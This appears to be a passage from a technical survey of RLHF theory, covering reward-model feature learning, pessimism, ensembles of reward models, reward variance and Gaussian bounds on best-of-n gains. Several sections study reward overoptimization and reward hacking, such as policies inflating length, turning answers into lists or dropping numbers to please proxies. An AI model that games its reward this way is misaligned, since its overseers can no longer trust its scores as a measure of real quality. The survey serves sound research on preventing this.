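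The theorem's proof expands the signal at high temperatures and shows that it is nonzero there. It does not cover low temperatures, so the theorem does not show that training fails below the threshold. For −He₄ without noise, the signal is zero at infinite temperature, and its derivative with respect to 1/β₁ is the average of y²·exp(y/β₁)·(z² − 1). That average is positive at every temperature, so the signal keeps getting stronger as the temperature falls.

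This calculation averages over unlimited data, so low temperatures may still do harm when the dataset is finite. At β₁ = 5, a sample with a reward of 6 gets about three times the weight of one with a reward of 0. At β₁ = 0.5, it gets 163,000 times the weight, so a handful of samples could dominate the average in a finite dataset. This fits Higuchi and colleagues' explanation for the threshold, which they offer as an interpretation and do not prove.

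The good sample counts also depend partly on the choice of link. Higuchi and colleagues assume a polynomial with an upper limit, and polynomials always have a generative exponent of 1 or 2. Damian and colleagues constructed smooth links with arbitrarily large generative exponents, for which efficient algorithms would need far more data. Nobody knows which kind of link best fits human preferences, or whether a single-index model fits them at all.

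### Fitting the last layer and using the scores

Once enough neurons point the right way, the second stage freezes their directions, gives each neuron a random offset and fits only the output weights. It uses ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large weights. It again weights the samples exponentially, now at a separate deployment temperature β₂.

Weighting by the labels makes the fitted reward too high, because samples with positive noise count for more. With noise between −1 and 1 and β₂ = 0.2, the fit is 0.8 too high everywhere. This doesn't affect the policy in the model, since a shared shift cancels out in the tilt. It would matter if some kinds of response had noisier labels than others. If the noise for one kind were between −2 and 2, its fitted reward would be 1.8 too high, and the policy would favour it over the less noisy kind by an extra point of reward.

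The policy is the exact exponential tilt of the fitted reward at β₂. Higuchi and colleagues compare its average true reward with that of an ideal policy, which tilts the true reward at a target temperature β*. They split the difference as

value gap = temperature term + truncation term + learning term

The temperature term is the average true reward lost by deploying at β₂ instead of β*, even with a perfect reward model. At low temperatures, the average true reward under −He₄ is about 6 − β/2, so deploying at 0.2 when the target is 0.1 lowers it by about 0.05.

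The truncation term comes from a restriction on the policy. A fitted polynomial can grow rapidly far from the data, so its exponential might have no finite average. Higuchi and colleagues avoid this by restricting the policy to inputs within a fixed radius, measured only in the directions that the reward models use. The resulting term is at most a constant times β₂.

The learning term covers the errors of the fitted reward, and its bound worsens as the temperature falls. One part of the bound depends on how well the recovered neurons can represent the true reward. The other, the sampling part, shrinks only as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of samples. For −He₄ with label weights, halving β₂ multiplies the sampling part by 2.6, and offsetting that increase takes 45 times as many samples. These figures assume a fixed coverage factor, which measures how well the weighted data represent the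 policies between the ideal one and the learned one. Higuchi and colleagues assume a limit on that factor because it depends on the fitted reward.

These bounds define a set of admissible deployment temperatures, at which the learning term stays below a chosen tolerance. More samples or better-aligned neurons enlarge the set. If the target temperature falls outside it, the rule is to use the admissible temperature with the smallest remaining loss. This rule describes the trade-off but gives no usable number, because the constants and the coverage limit are unknown for any real model.

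### Why an imperfect proxy makes the bound worse

Developers cannot weight new responses by their true rewards, so Higuchi and colleagues also analyse weights of exp(r₀(x)/β₂), where r₀ is a preliminary reward model, or surrogate. These weights favour responses that the surrogate scores highly, whether or not their true rewards are high. If the surrogate has a narrow peak in the wrong place, most of the weight falls there and the regression has few effective samples elsewhere.

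The bound accounts for this with a factor C, the largest amount by which the surrogate's weights multiply the density of any input. The error from imperfect features grows with √C and the sampling error with C^(1/4). If C is 100, those factors are 10 and about 3.2.

In the worst case, C grows as β₂ to the power −k, where k is the number of dimensions spanned by θ and all the neurons' directions. With k = 10, making up for a halved temperature takes about 16,000 times as many samples, compared with 45 times as many with label weights. If the surrogate has a single smooth peak inside the permitted region, the factor of 16,000 falls to about 500. Only some of the neurons need to align with θ, and the others can point anywhere, so k may be large in a wide network.

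Higuchi and colleagues write that the result "identifies a statistical mechanism behind proxy mismatch and reward overoptimization". That is a reasonable account of what could go wrong, because a lower temperature shifts both the training weights and the policy toward extreme scores, where a small error in the reward model has the largest effect.

The theorem does not adequately explain overoptimization, because it gives only an upper bound on the value gap. The true reward could keep improving even as this bound rises with falling temperature. The bound also grows without limit, whereas rewards inside the permitted radius differ by a finite amount, so at low enough temperatures it exceeds any possible gap and provides no information. Showing overoptimization would require a lower bound on the loss or a simulation in which the true reward peaks and then declines. The paper has neither, and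 its appendices contain proofs but no experiments, even on the two-layer network it analyses.

Another likely cause of overoptimization is unusual responses that the reward model badly overrates. The radius excludes the most extreme of these by barring the policy from inputs far from the data.

The training procedure also differs from ordinary RLHF. In RLHF, annotators supply comparisons, so there is no numerical label y to put in the exponential. Reward-model training usually weights every comparison equally, so β₁ has no direct counterpart. The nearest equivalent is RLHF in several rounds, where developers collect new comparisons on responses from the latest policy. Those data already lean toward responses the previous reward model scored highly, much as the surrogate's weights do.

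The theory also cannot explain why measured gold-reward curves differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because its policy is an exact tilt.

Finally, the sample counts are for a search from a random start, while reward models start from pretrained language models. If pretraining has already brought a neuron to an alignment of 0.5, the push under −He₄ is proportional to 0.5³, or 1/8, and the slow early phase disappears. Tsiolis and colleagues note that the rest of training then takes a number of samples roughly proportional to d. A developer cannot measure the starting alignment in a real reward model, because the right direction is unknown.

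### A higher temperature early, a lower one later

The practical suggestion is to keep the temperature moderately high while the reward model is learning its features, then lower it once they have formed. The temperature should be only moderately high because the first stage needs more samples as β₁ increases. Higuchi and colleagues compare this to schedules that start RLHF with a strong KL penalty and relax it over time.

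The comparison is loose because their β₁ sets the weights on the reward model's training samples, whereas a KL penalty acts on the policy, usually after the reward model has finished training. Scheduling the penalty could still help for other reasons, but the theorem on feature learning does not directly support it.

Higuchi and colleagues did not test either version on a language model. A fair test would be to train copies of one reward model with different early temperatures and the same final temperature, then compare the gold reward of policies optimized against them. It should include a copy trained without exponential weights, since Tsiolis and colleagues reach the same favourable sample count by reusing batches.

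### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Text does not resemble a list of independent Gaussian numbers, but some results proved for Gaussian inputs also hold for other inputs. In *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) study losses that depend on the input only through a few weighted sums of its coordinates, as in a single-index model. They prove that as the dimension grows, the main course of training is the same for any inputs whose coordinates are independent and match the Gaussian's mean and variance, provided the distribution has enough finite moments.

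The reason is the central limit theorem. A weighted sum of many small independent terms is nearly normal even if the terms are not. The approximation requires both the starting weights and the hidden direction to be spread over many coordinates, with no entry much larger than 1/√d. Gheissari and Jagannath show that weights that start spread out stay that way during training.

The argument fails when the direction θ is concentrated on one coordinate. Suppose every input coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If θ spreads evenly over 4,096 coordinates, z is close to normal and −He₄ behaves as before. If θ lies along a single coordinate, z is always +1 or −1 and the reward is 2 for every input, so no algorithm could learn anything. Gheissari and Jagannath prove a related failure for phase retrieval, a standard single-index problem, where training proceeds differently if the starting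 weights line up with a coordinate.

The second negative result matters more for sample counts. The small random fluctuations around points where the average push is zero depend on the input distribution, even when all the weights are spread out. For −He₄, a random start lies close to such a point, and most of the d³ samples are used to escape it. The universality theorem covers only a number of steps proportional to d, so it does not show that the d³ count holds for other input distributions.

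In *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*, Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023) instead look for conditions under which gradient descent still finds the direction. They find them for some inputs that lack the Gaussian's symmetry, but they assume that the link is known. Tsiolis and colleagues cite work by others on spherically symmetric inputs and on inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others.

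The internal features of a language model are correlated, which violates Gheissari and Jagannath's independence assumption. Some features may also matter far more than others, which would violate the requirement that the weights be spread out. Developers can still reasonably expect some rewards to be much harder to learn than others, but they have no grounds for using the exponents to estimate how many comparisons to buy.

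### When the link to preferences is unknown

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Nathan Kallus applies a single-index model to the curve relating rewards to annotators' choices. The reward can depend on the prompt and response in any way the policy class can express, and the inputs need not be Gaussian.

The derivation starts from the exponential tilt, in which the log ratio of the optimal policy π to the starting policy π₀, log(π/π₀), equals the reward divided by the temperature, plus a constant for each prompt. Subtracting the values for two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant. The probability that an annotator prefers one response is therefore an increasing function of that difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, assumes this function is the Bradley–Terry curve. Kallus does not assume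 a particular shape for the function, and the unknown temperature becomes part of it.

Assuming the wrong curve distorts the sizes of reward gaps even when their order is correct. In one of Kallus's test settings, annotators hardly notice small differences. They choose the better response 51% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 94% of the time when it is 2. Someone who assumed a Bradley–Terry curve would conclude that the second gap is nearly 80 times as large as the first, when it is only 4 times as large. A policy tilted toward the inferred rewards would then give too little weight to moderate improvements.

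Kallus proposes three ways to avoid assuming a curve. The first alternates between updating the policy and fitting the best increasing curve to the choices. The second estimates the curve by smoothing the observed choices over comparisons with similar gaps. The third ranks comparisons against each other, because a comparison with a larger gap should be more likely to favour the better response.

He tested them first on artificial data, with 10 possible responses, 1,000 comparisons per run and 1,000 runs. All the methods did well when the Bradley–Terry curve was correct. As the true curve moved away from it, DPO got worse, and so did the ranking method, which uses a Bradley–Terry-shaped loss in practice. The fitted increasing curve was robust to this change but performed less well overall, and smoothing did best throughout.

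A second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model supplying the true rewards. Kallus drew preferences for 5,000 pairs of responses from curves of varying shape and compared the trained policies at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. DPO again performed worse when it assumed the wrong curve, and the new methods were less affected. This time the ranking method was the most stable, and the other two were noisy.

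Kallus advises reading that result qualitatively, and the experiment's settings justify his caution. Each run took 100 steps with four comparisons per step, so it used only 400 of the 5,000. He evaluated the policies on 64 prompts from the set that supplied the training data and repeated the experiment four times. The curves were also artificial, so the experiment does not show how far real annotators depart from Bradley–Terry.

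The theory assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that one curve describes every comparison. If annotators are less reliable on technical prompts than on casual ones, no single curve fits. The guarantees also apply to the best fit over all policies in the class, whether or not gradient descent can find it, so the theory does not address the search for features that Higuchi and colleagues study. A flexible curve can correct the size of a reward gap, but it would not stop a model from rewarding length if the model learned to do so from the comparisons.

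## Judging a reward model before optimizing against it

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. As Liu and colleagues point out, the model must also stay reliable on the responses that optimization steers the policy toward, which may be unlike any that annotators compared. Theorists have studied two properties that held-out accuracy does not measure: how uncertain each score is, and how far apart the scores are for responses the policy is likely to give.

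### How an accurate estimate leads to a bad policy

In their 2023 analysis of linear rewards on d fixed features, Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the weights that logistic regression estimates from n comparisons. If the comparisons vary in every feature, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate θ̂ and the true weights θ* satisfy

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²·n) )

where C is a constant. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward gaps, taken over the pairs in the dataset. With enough comparisons, the estimated gaps are therefore accurate on average for those pairs. The bound gives no direct assurance about other pairs.

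The number γ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the more likely choice in the most one-sided comparison that the assumptions allow. If rewards can differ by at most 2 points, γ is 0.105. If they can differ by up to 5 points, γ is 0.0066, and the same guarantee takes about 250 times as many comparisons, because when annotators nearly always choose the same response, their choices provide little information about the size of the difference in reward.

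An example with two features shows how the estimate can mislead a policy. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0), so only the first feature matters, and the estimated weights are (0.95, 0.8), with standard errors of 0.05 and 1.0. About 2,000 comparisons would give these standard errors if the two responses typically differed by 1 in the first feature but by only 0.05 in the second. On such pairs the reward model looks very accurate, because annotators choose the better response 73% of the time and the model predicts between 71% and 73%.

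Now suppose the policy can give either a response with features (1, 0) or one with features (0, 2).

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Standard error | Estimate minus one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 1.60 | 2.00 | −0.40 |

A policy that maximizes the estimated reward chooses (0, 2), whose true reward is zero. The estimate of 0.8 is within one standard error of the truth, so the regression error is not unusual, but the response's score depends on a weight that the data barely constrain. Subtracting one standard error from each score reverses the choice, and anything more than a third of a standard error would be enough. Scoring a response by a low estimate of its reward is called pessimism.

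Zhu and colleagues prove that a larger dataset need not fix the problem. As in their example of a response compared only once, a single unlucky comparison is the cause. This time there are four responses, with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Annotators compare the first response with the second n − 1 times, and the second with the third once. If the second wins that single comparison, the regression gives a positive weight to a feature that the two bad responses share, and the policy typically chooses one of them. The average loss is at least 0.1 however large n becomes, while the loss of a pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

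The best response in that example never appears in a comparison. A pessimistic method can still find it, because it differs from the third response in the same feature that separates the first from the second, and the data measure that feature n − 1 times. The theory's coverage requirement is therefore that the data represent the features of good responses well, even if the responses themselves are missing.

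### What pessimism guarantees

The full method considers every set of weights consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level. It scores each policy by its average reward under the least favourable set, and picks the policy with the highest score.

If the true weights are among those considered, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. Because the chosen policy's pessimistic value is at least as high as the best policy's, its loss is then no greater than the amount by which the method undervalues the best policy. That amount is small when the data cover the best policy's features, and it shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). This bound holds however poorly the data cover bad responses.

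The same argument works with any other policy in place of the best one, so a pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, though it may miss a better one that they don't. If the true weights in the table had been (1, 0.8), the response (0, 2) would have been worth 1.6, and a pessimistic policy would have lost 0.6 of a point by avoiding it. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor under the same coverage.

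The result depends heavily on the features being known and fixed. When Zhu and colleagues extend the error bound to nonlinear rewards, it gains a term that does not shrink with more data, and they leave removing it as an open problem. A neural network also has no simple formula for the set of plausible weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near familiar responses. But the penalty on a change in the policy does not depend on how certain the estimated improvement in reward is.

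Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that real data rarely meet the coverage conditions for recovering the reward weights in high dimensions. They prove a bound on the policy's loss that falls as 1/√n under a weaker condition, in which the dataset's features gradually fill the space that matters. Here n is the number of prompts, and the algorithm receives the true reward of every response, so the bound does not cover errors in a learned reward model, which are the errors pessimism is meant to handle.

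### Ensembles in place of standard errors

Researchers who want pessimism with neural networks usually train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and made a second version of the dataset with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five proxy models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

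Three ways to combine scores from five reward models are to take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose one response gets scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and another gets 4.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The second response has the higher mean, 1.2 to 1.0, because one model overrates it. The first ranks higher by lowest score, 0.9 to 0.4, and by the mean minus 0.5 times the variance, 1.0 to 0.2.

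Coste and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. The two pessimistic rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy, as one would expect if a single faulty model can pull up the mean.

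Under PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance. Disagreement among the five models provides some evidence about the mechanism. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but by only about 20% when the score included a variance penalty.

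These are strong results for a pessimistic approach, but the set-up may have favoured it. Coste and colleagues trained every reward model for five epochs, even with a quarter of the labels wrong, so the single comparison models may have memorized many errors. Their label noise was also random, whereas human annotators can share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, that every model trained on their choices may learn.

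### Mistakes that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and came to a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained copy.

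The 25 reward models performed almost identically on held-out data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs picked different summaries from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Reward models with the same test accuracy can therefore lead to quite different policies.

Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling, the summary chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the reward models' errors. A second judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not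 been given those comparisons, also rated ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

Eisenstein and colleagues found less benefit from pessimism itself. Taking the lowest score across reward models did worse overall than the other rules, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. Comparisons do not fix the zero point of each model's scores, so to make the lowest score meaningful, they added a training penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair toward a sum of zero.

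The experiments' most important finding is that some errors remain however an ensemble combines its reward models' scores. In a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. In the summary task, length doubled, as did the longest sequence of text shared with the original post. A policy trained for factual consistency began to leave out numbers. In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble rewarded the change, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem.

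In the linear model, if the comparisons vary in every feature, the logistic regression has only one best solution, so retraining it on the same data with a new seed gives the same weights. Five such models would all give the second feature in the earlier example a weight of 0.8, and their disagreement would be zero even though the true standard error is 1.0. Neural networks vary with the seed, but that variation need not match the uncertainty from limited data.

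Training each member on a different resample of the comparisons matches the theory more closely, but an early attempt was also disappointing. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts that Gleave and Irving tried it in 2022 and found that the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. When they used disagreement between members to decide which comparisons to label next, they did no better than with random choices. Their method was similar to Zhu and colleagues' suggestion of choosing pairs whose feature differences the data cover poorly. Gleave and Irving attributed the poor results partly to the members' common base model.

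Later work has mostly tried to estimate uncertainty with less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several variants, including multiple scoring layers on one shared network, ensembles trained with LoRA, and averages of several models' parameters. One study it cites found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than separate scoring layers. These methods save computation by sharing a pretrained network, an arrangement that Eisenstein and colleagues found less robust.

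Two papers from June 2026 estimate reward uncertainty without an ensemble. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) has the reward model predict a distribution of rewards for each response and derives a pessimistic score from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), which considers ensembles too resource-intensive for online RLHF, trains one model to predict calibrated reward ranges and reduces the influence of uncertain responses on the policy. It calibrates these ranges with conformal prediction, whose standard guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration data. An optimized policy's responses may not resemble that data, so the weakness Eisenstein and colleagues found could return in another form.

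It is hard to tell how many developers use pessimism in production. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a published recipe for training reasoning models, describes a different remedy, which is to use a single larger reward model. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, the policy raised its score by writing longer responses. With one of 72 billion, response length was much more stable and the policy did better on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. This is only one recipe and may not be typical.

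### Scores too close together to learn from

A reward model can also fail by ranking responses correctly but giving them nearly equal scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn at random. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model can have a variance close to zero.

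Suppose a policy gives a good response and a bad one with equal probability. Policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO, shifts probability toward the good response at a rate proportional to the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0.01, probability therefore initially shifts 100 times more slowly than with a gap of 1, even though the reward model ranks the responses correctly in both cases.

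If all the gaps between a reward model's scores were small, a developer could widen them by multiplying every score by 100. That does not work when the large gaps involve responses the policy rarely produces. For example, a reward model might score three likely answers 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 and an absurd, very unlikely one −1. Its scores span a wide range but barely differ among the likely answers. For this reason, Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances.

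Their main theorem shows that raising the average reward on any prompt by a fixed amount requires a training time of at least a constant times V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. This holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly. In the example with two responses, reducing the gap from 1 to 0.01 divides the variance by 10,000 and raises the theorem's minimum time by a factor of about 22. Training actually starts 100 times slower, so the theorem can understate the slowdown.

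The theorem applies to any policy that generates text one token at a time through a softmax, including ordinary language models. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Two further theorems assume a much simpler *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every complete response and so cannot generalize from one response to a similar one. For such policies, Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model gives one good response a high score and ranks nearly all the others in the wrong order. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy.

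The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold model. Five proxies were trained on different mixtures of comparisons. Some pairs came from the starting policy and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. A sixth reward model was the gold model with its scores compressed but their order unchanged.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
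|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage faded with longer training, as the gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could decline. Training on more accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

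After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the increase in gold reward was 0.83. For accuracy it was −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations cover only a handful of reward models, and the artificial "squeezed" one has a large effect on them. The five ordinary proxies rank the same by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses. The experiment confirms that accuracy is not enough, but it does not show that accuracy misleads developers who measure it on the policy's own responses.

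Measuring accuracy on responses the policy did not write was misleading. Of the five proxies, the one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback and the lowest on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this profile train policies poorly and tend to cause reward hacking.

A second experiment used four public reward models to train policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model differed between policies, consistent with the theorem for tabular policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward but not in gold reward, so high variance alone was not enough to identify the best reward model.

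Reward variance matters much less for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, even when its scores are close together.

### Errors that help and errors that do nothing

Some ranking errors can speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that policy gradient pushes a response in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 50%, and all others have a reward of 0. The average reward is then 0.26. The push toward the mediocre response is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, about 16 times the push toward the excellent one, 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074.

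If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of 0, the average reward falls to 0.01. The push toward the excellent response rises slightly, to 0.0099, and the mediocre response begins to lose probability. Shang and colleagues prove that without such an error, training can stall near a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. Their proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy with fixed features.

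They also prove that wrong scores for very unlikely responses hardly affect training. But how unlikely a response must be at the start depends on the length of training, and this threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. The result therefore applies to short runs, and in a longer run the model may still find and exploit those responses.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Evaluations of benchmarks broadly agree with the theory that accuracy is a better guide for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six parts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results. They were also helpful for PPO, but a high-scoring reward model could still produce a poor policy if the two came from different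 model lineages, so choosing the top model on the leaderboard can lead to a worse policy.

The sixth part, Ties, measures more than accuracy. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. According to the variance theory, this is part of what accuracy misses, but Ties tests it on the benchmark's responses rather than the policy's.

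*Nemotron-Cascade* reports a similar pattern from a full training recipe. RewardBench scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, but a higher score did not always produce a better ArenaHard result. Weaknesses of particular reward models, such as a tendency to reward length, mattered more. The effect also depended on the task. Policies trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored about 3% higher on a mathematics benchmark than those trained with the 7-billion-parameter one, but coding scores differed by no more than 1%.

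Newer measures are designed to better predict how a policy will perform after optimization. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks have. Shang and colleagues instead modified accuracy by weighting each mistake by its expected harm to a particular policy. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

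*R-Align* (2026) used two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same settings. The reward models had similar scores on three benchmarks. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its average performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, so a developer tracking only that reward would have missed the collapse. A short trial run can expose such a failure before a full run if the developer evaluates the policy with something other than the reward model being tested.

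## Predicting the gain from optimizing harder

A developer who has chosen a reward model must decide how hard to optimize against it. Best-of-1,000 takes over 60 times as much sampling as best-of-16, and a longer reinforcement learning run uses more compute and moves the policy further from its starting point. The simplest Gaussian model gives a formula for the gain from optimizing harder. Gao and colleagues measured the same relationship in language models, so we can compare the formula with their results.

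### Gaussian reward plus Gaussian noise

Suppose the true reward X of the starting policy's responses to a prompt is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The proxy reward is P = X + Z, where the noise Z is independent of X and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation τ.

To find the expected true reward for a given proxy reward, write X = aP + W and choose a so that the remainder W is uncorrelated with P. The covariance of X and P is σ² and the variance of P is σ² + τ², so

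a = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Because W and P are jointly normal and uncorrelated, they are independent, and W averages zero whatever the value of P. A response with proxy reward p therefore has an expected true reward of a·p. Gao and colleagues prove this in an appendix and show that it holds approximately for noise that isn't normally distributed, provided the noise stays within narrow limits.

For best-of-n, let mₙ be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The winning proxy reward then averages mₙ·√(σ² + τ²), and multiplying by a gives

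expected gain in true reward = ρ · σ · mₙ, with ρ = σ / √(σ² + τ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward. The table shows the case of equal signal and noise variance, where ρ = 0.71. Gains are in standard deviations of the true reward, and the KL divergence comes from the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Expected maximum mₙ | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
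|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 6.04 | 3.02 |

Drawing more responses has quickly diminishing returns. The first 16 raise the true reward by 1.25, and the next 984 add only 1.04. Improving the reward model can take fewer resources than drawing more responses. Raising its correlation with the true reward from 0.71 to 0.9 helps as much as drawing 50 responses instead of 16.

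Noise affects exponential tilting slightly differently, because at a fixed temperature it increases how far the policy moves without changing the true gain. Tilting at temperature β raises the proxy reward by (σ² + τ²)/β, and multiplying by a leaves a true gain of σ²/β. The noise variance τ² cancels out of the gain but not out of the KL divergence, which is (σ² + τ²)/(2β²). When σ² = τ², the divergence is twice what it would be with a perfect proxy.

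Under both methods, the model predicts that more optimization always raises the true reward, however noisy the proxy is.

### Why the gain grows with the square root of the divergence

Tilting a Gaussian reward gives a gain of σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy. No policy with the same K can gain more, by a short argument that follows Aouad and colleagues.

Let μ be the starting policy's average reward. For any positive number t, define a tilted policy

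π_t(y) = π₀(y) · exp( t·(r(y) − μ) ) / Z_t

The KL divergence of any policy π from π_t cannot be negative. Expanding it gives

0 ≤ KL(π from π_t) = K − t·gain + log Z_t

where K is the divergence of π from the starting policy and the gain is the increase in average reward. For a Gaussian reward, log Z_t = t²σ²/2, so

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is

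gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The argument requires only an upper limit on Z_t, so it also covers rewards with lighter tails than a Gaussian. Mroueh, whose 2024 proof also covers best-of-n, points out that a better training algorithm cannot exceed the bound. The bound depends only on how rewards are distributed under the starting policy, and heavier tails permit larger gains.

Best-of-n comes close to the limit when rewards are Gaussian. At n = 16, the divergence is 1.84 nats, which limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations in the reward the developer selects on, and best-of-16 achieves 1.77. At n = 1,000, the limit is 3.44 and the gain is 3.24.

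The inequality is older than RLHF. Russo and Zou (2015) used it in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* to study selection bias in statistics. In their example, an analyst measures how strongly 2,000 genes correlate with weight change and reports the strongest correlation. That correlation will tend to be weaker in a new study, because it ranked first partly by chance. They prove that the average bias is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the noise in the estimates. If the analyst picks the largest of m independent Gaussian estimates, I is log m and the bound is σ√(2 log m). Choosing a response by its reward is the same problem, except that the developer wants the selected value to be high. Aouad and colleagues credit Russo and Zou with the square-root dependence.

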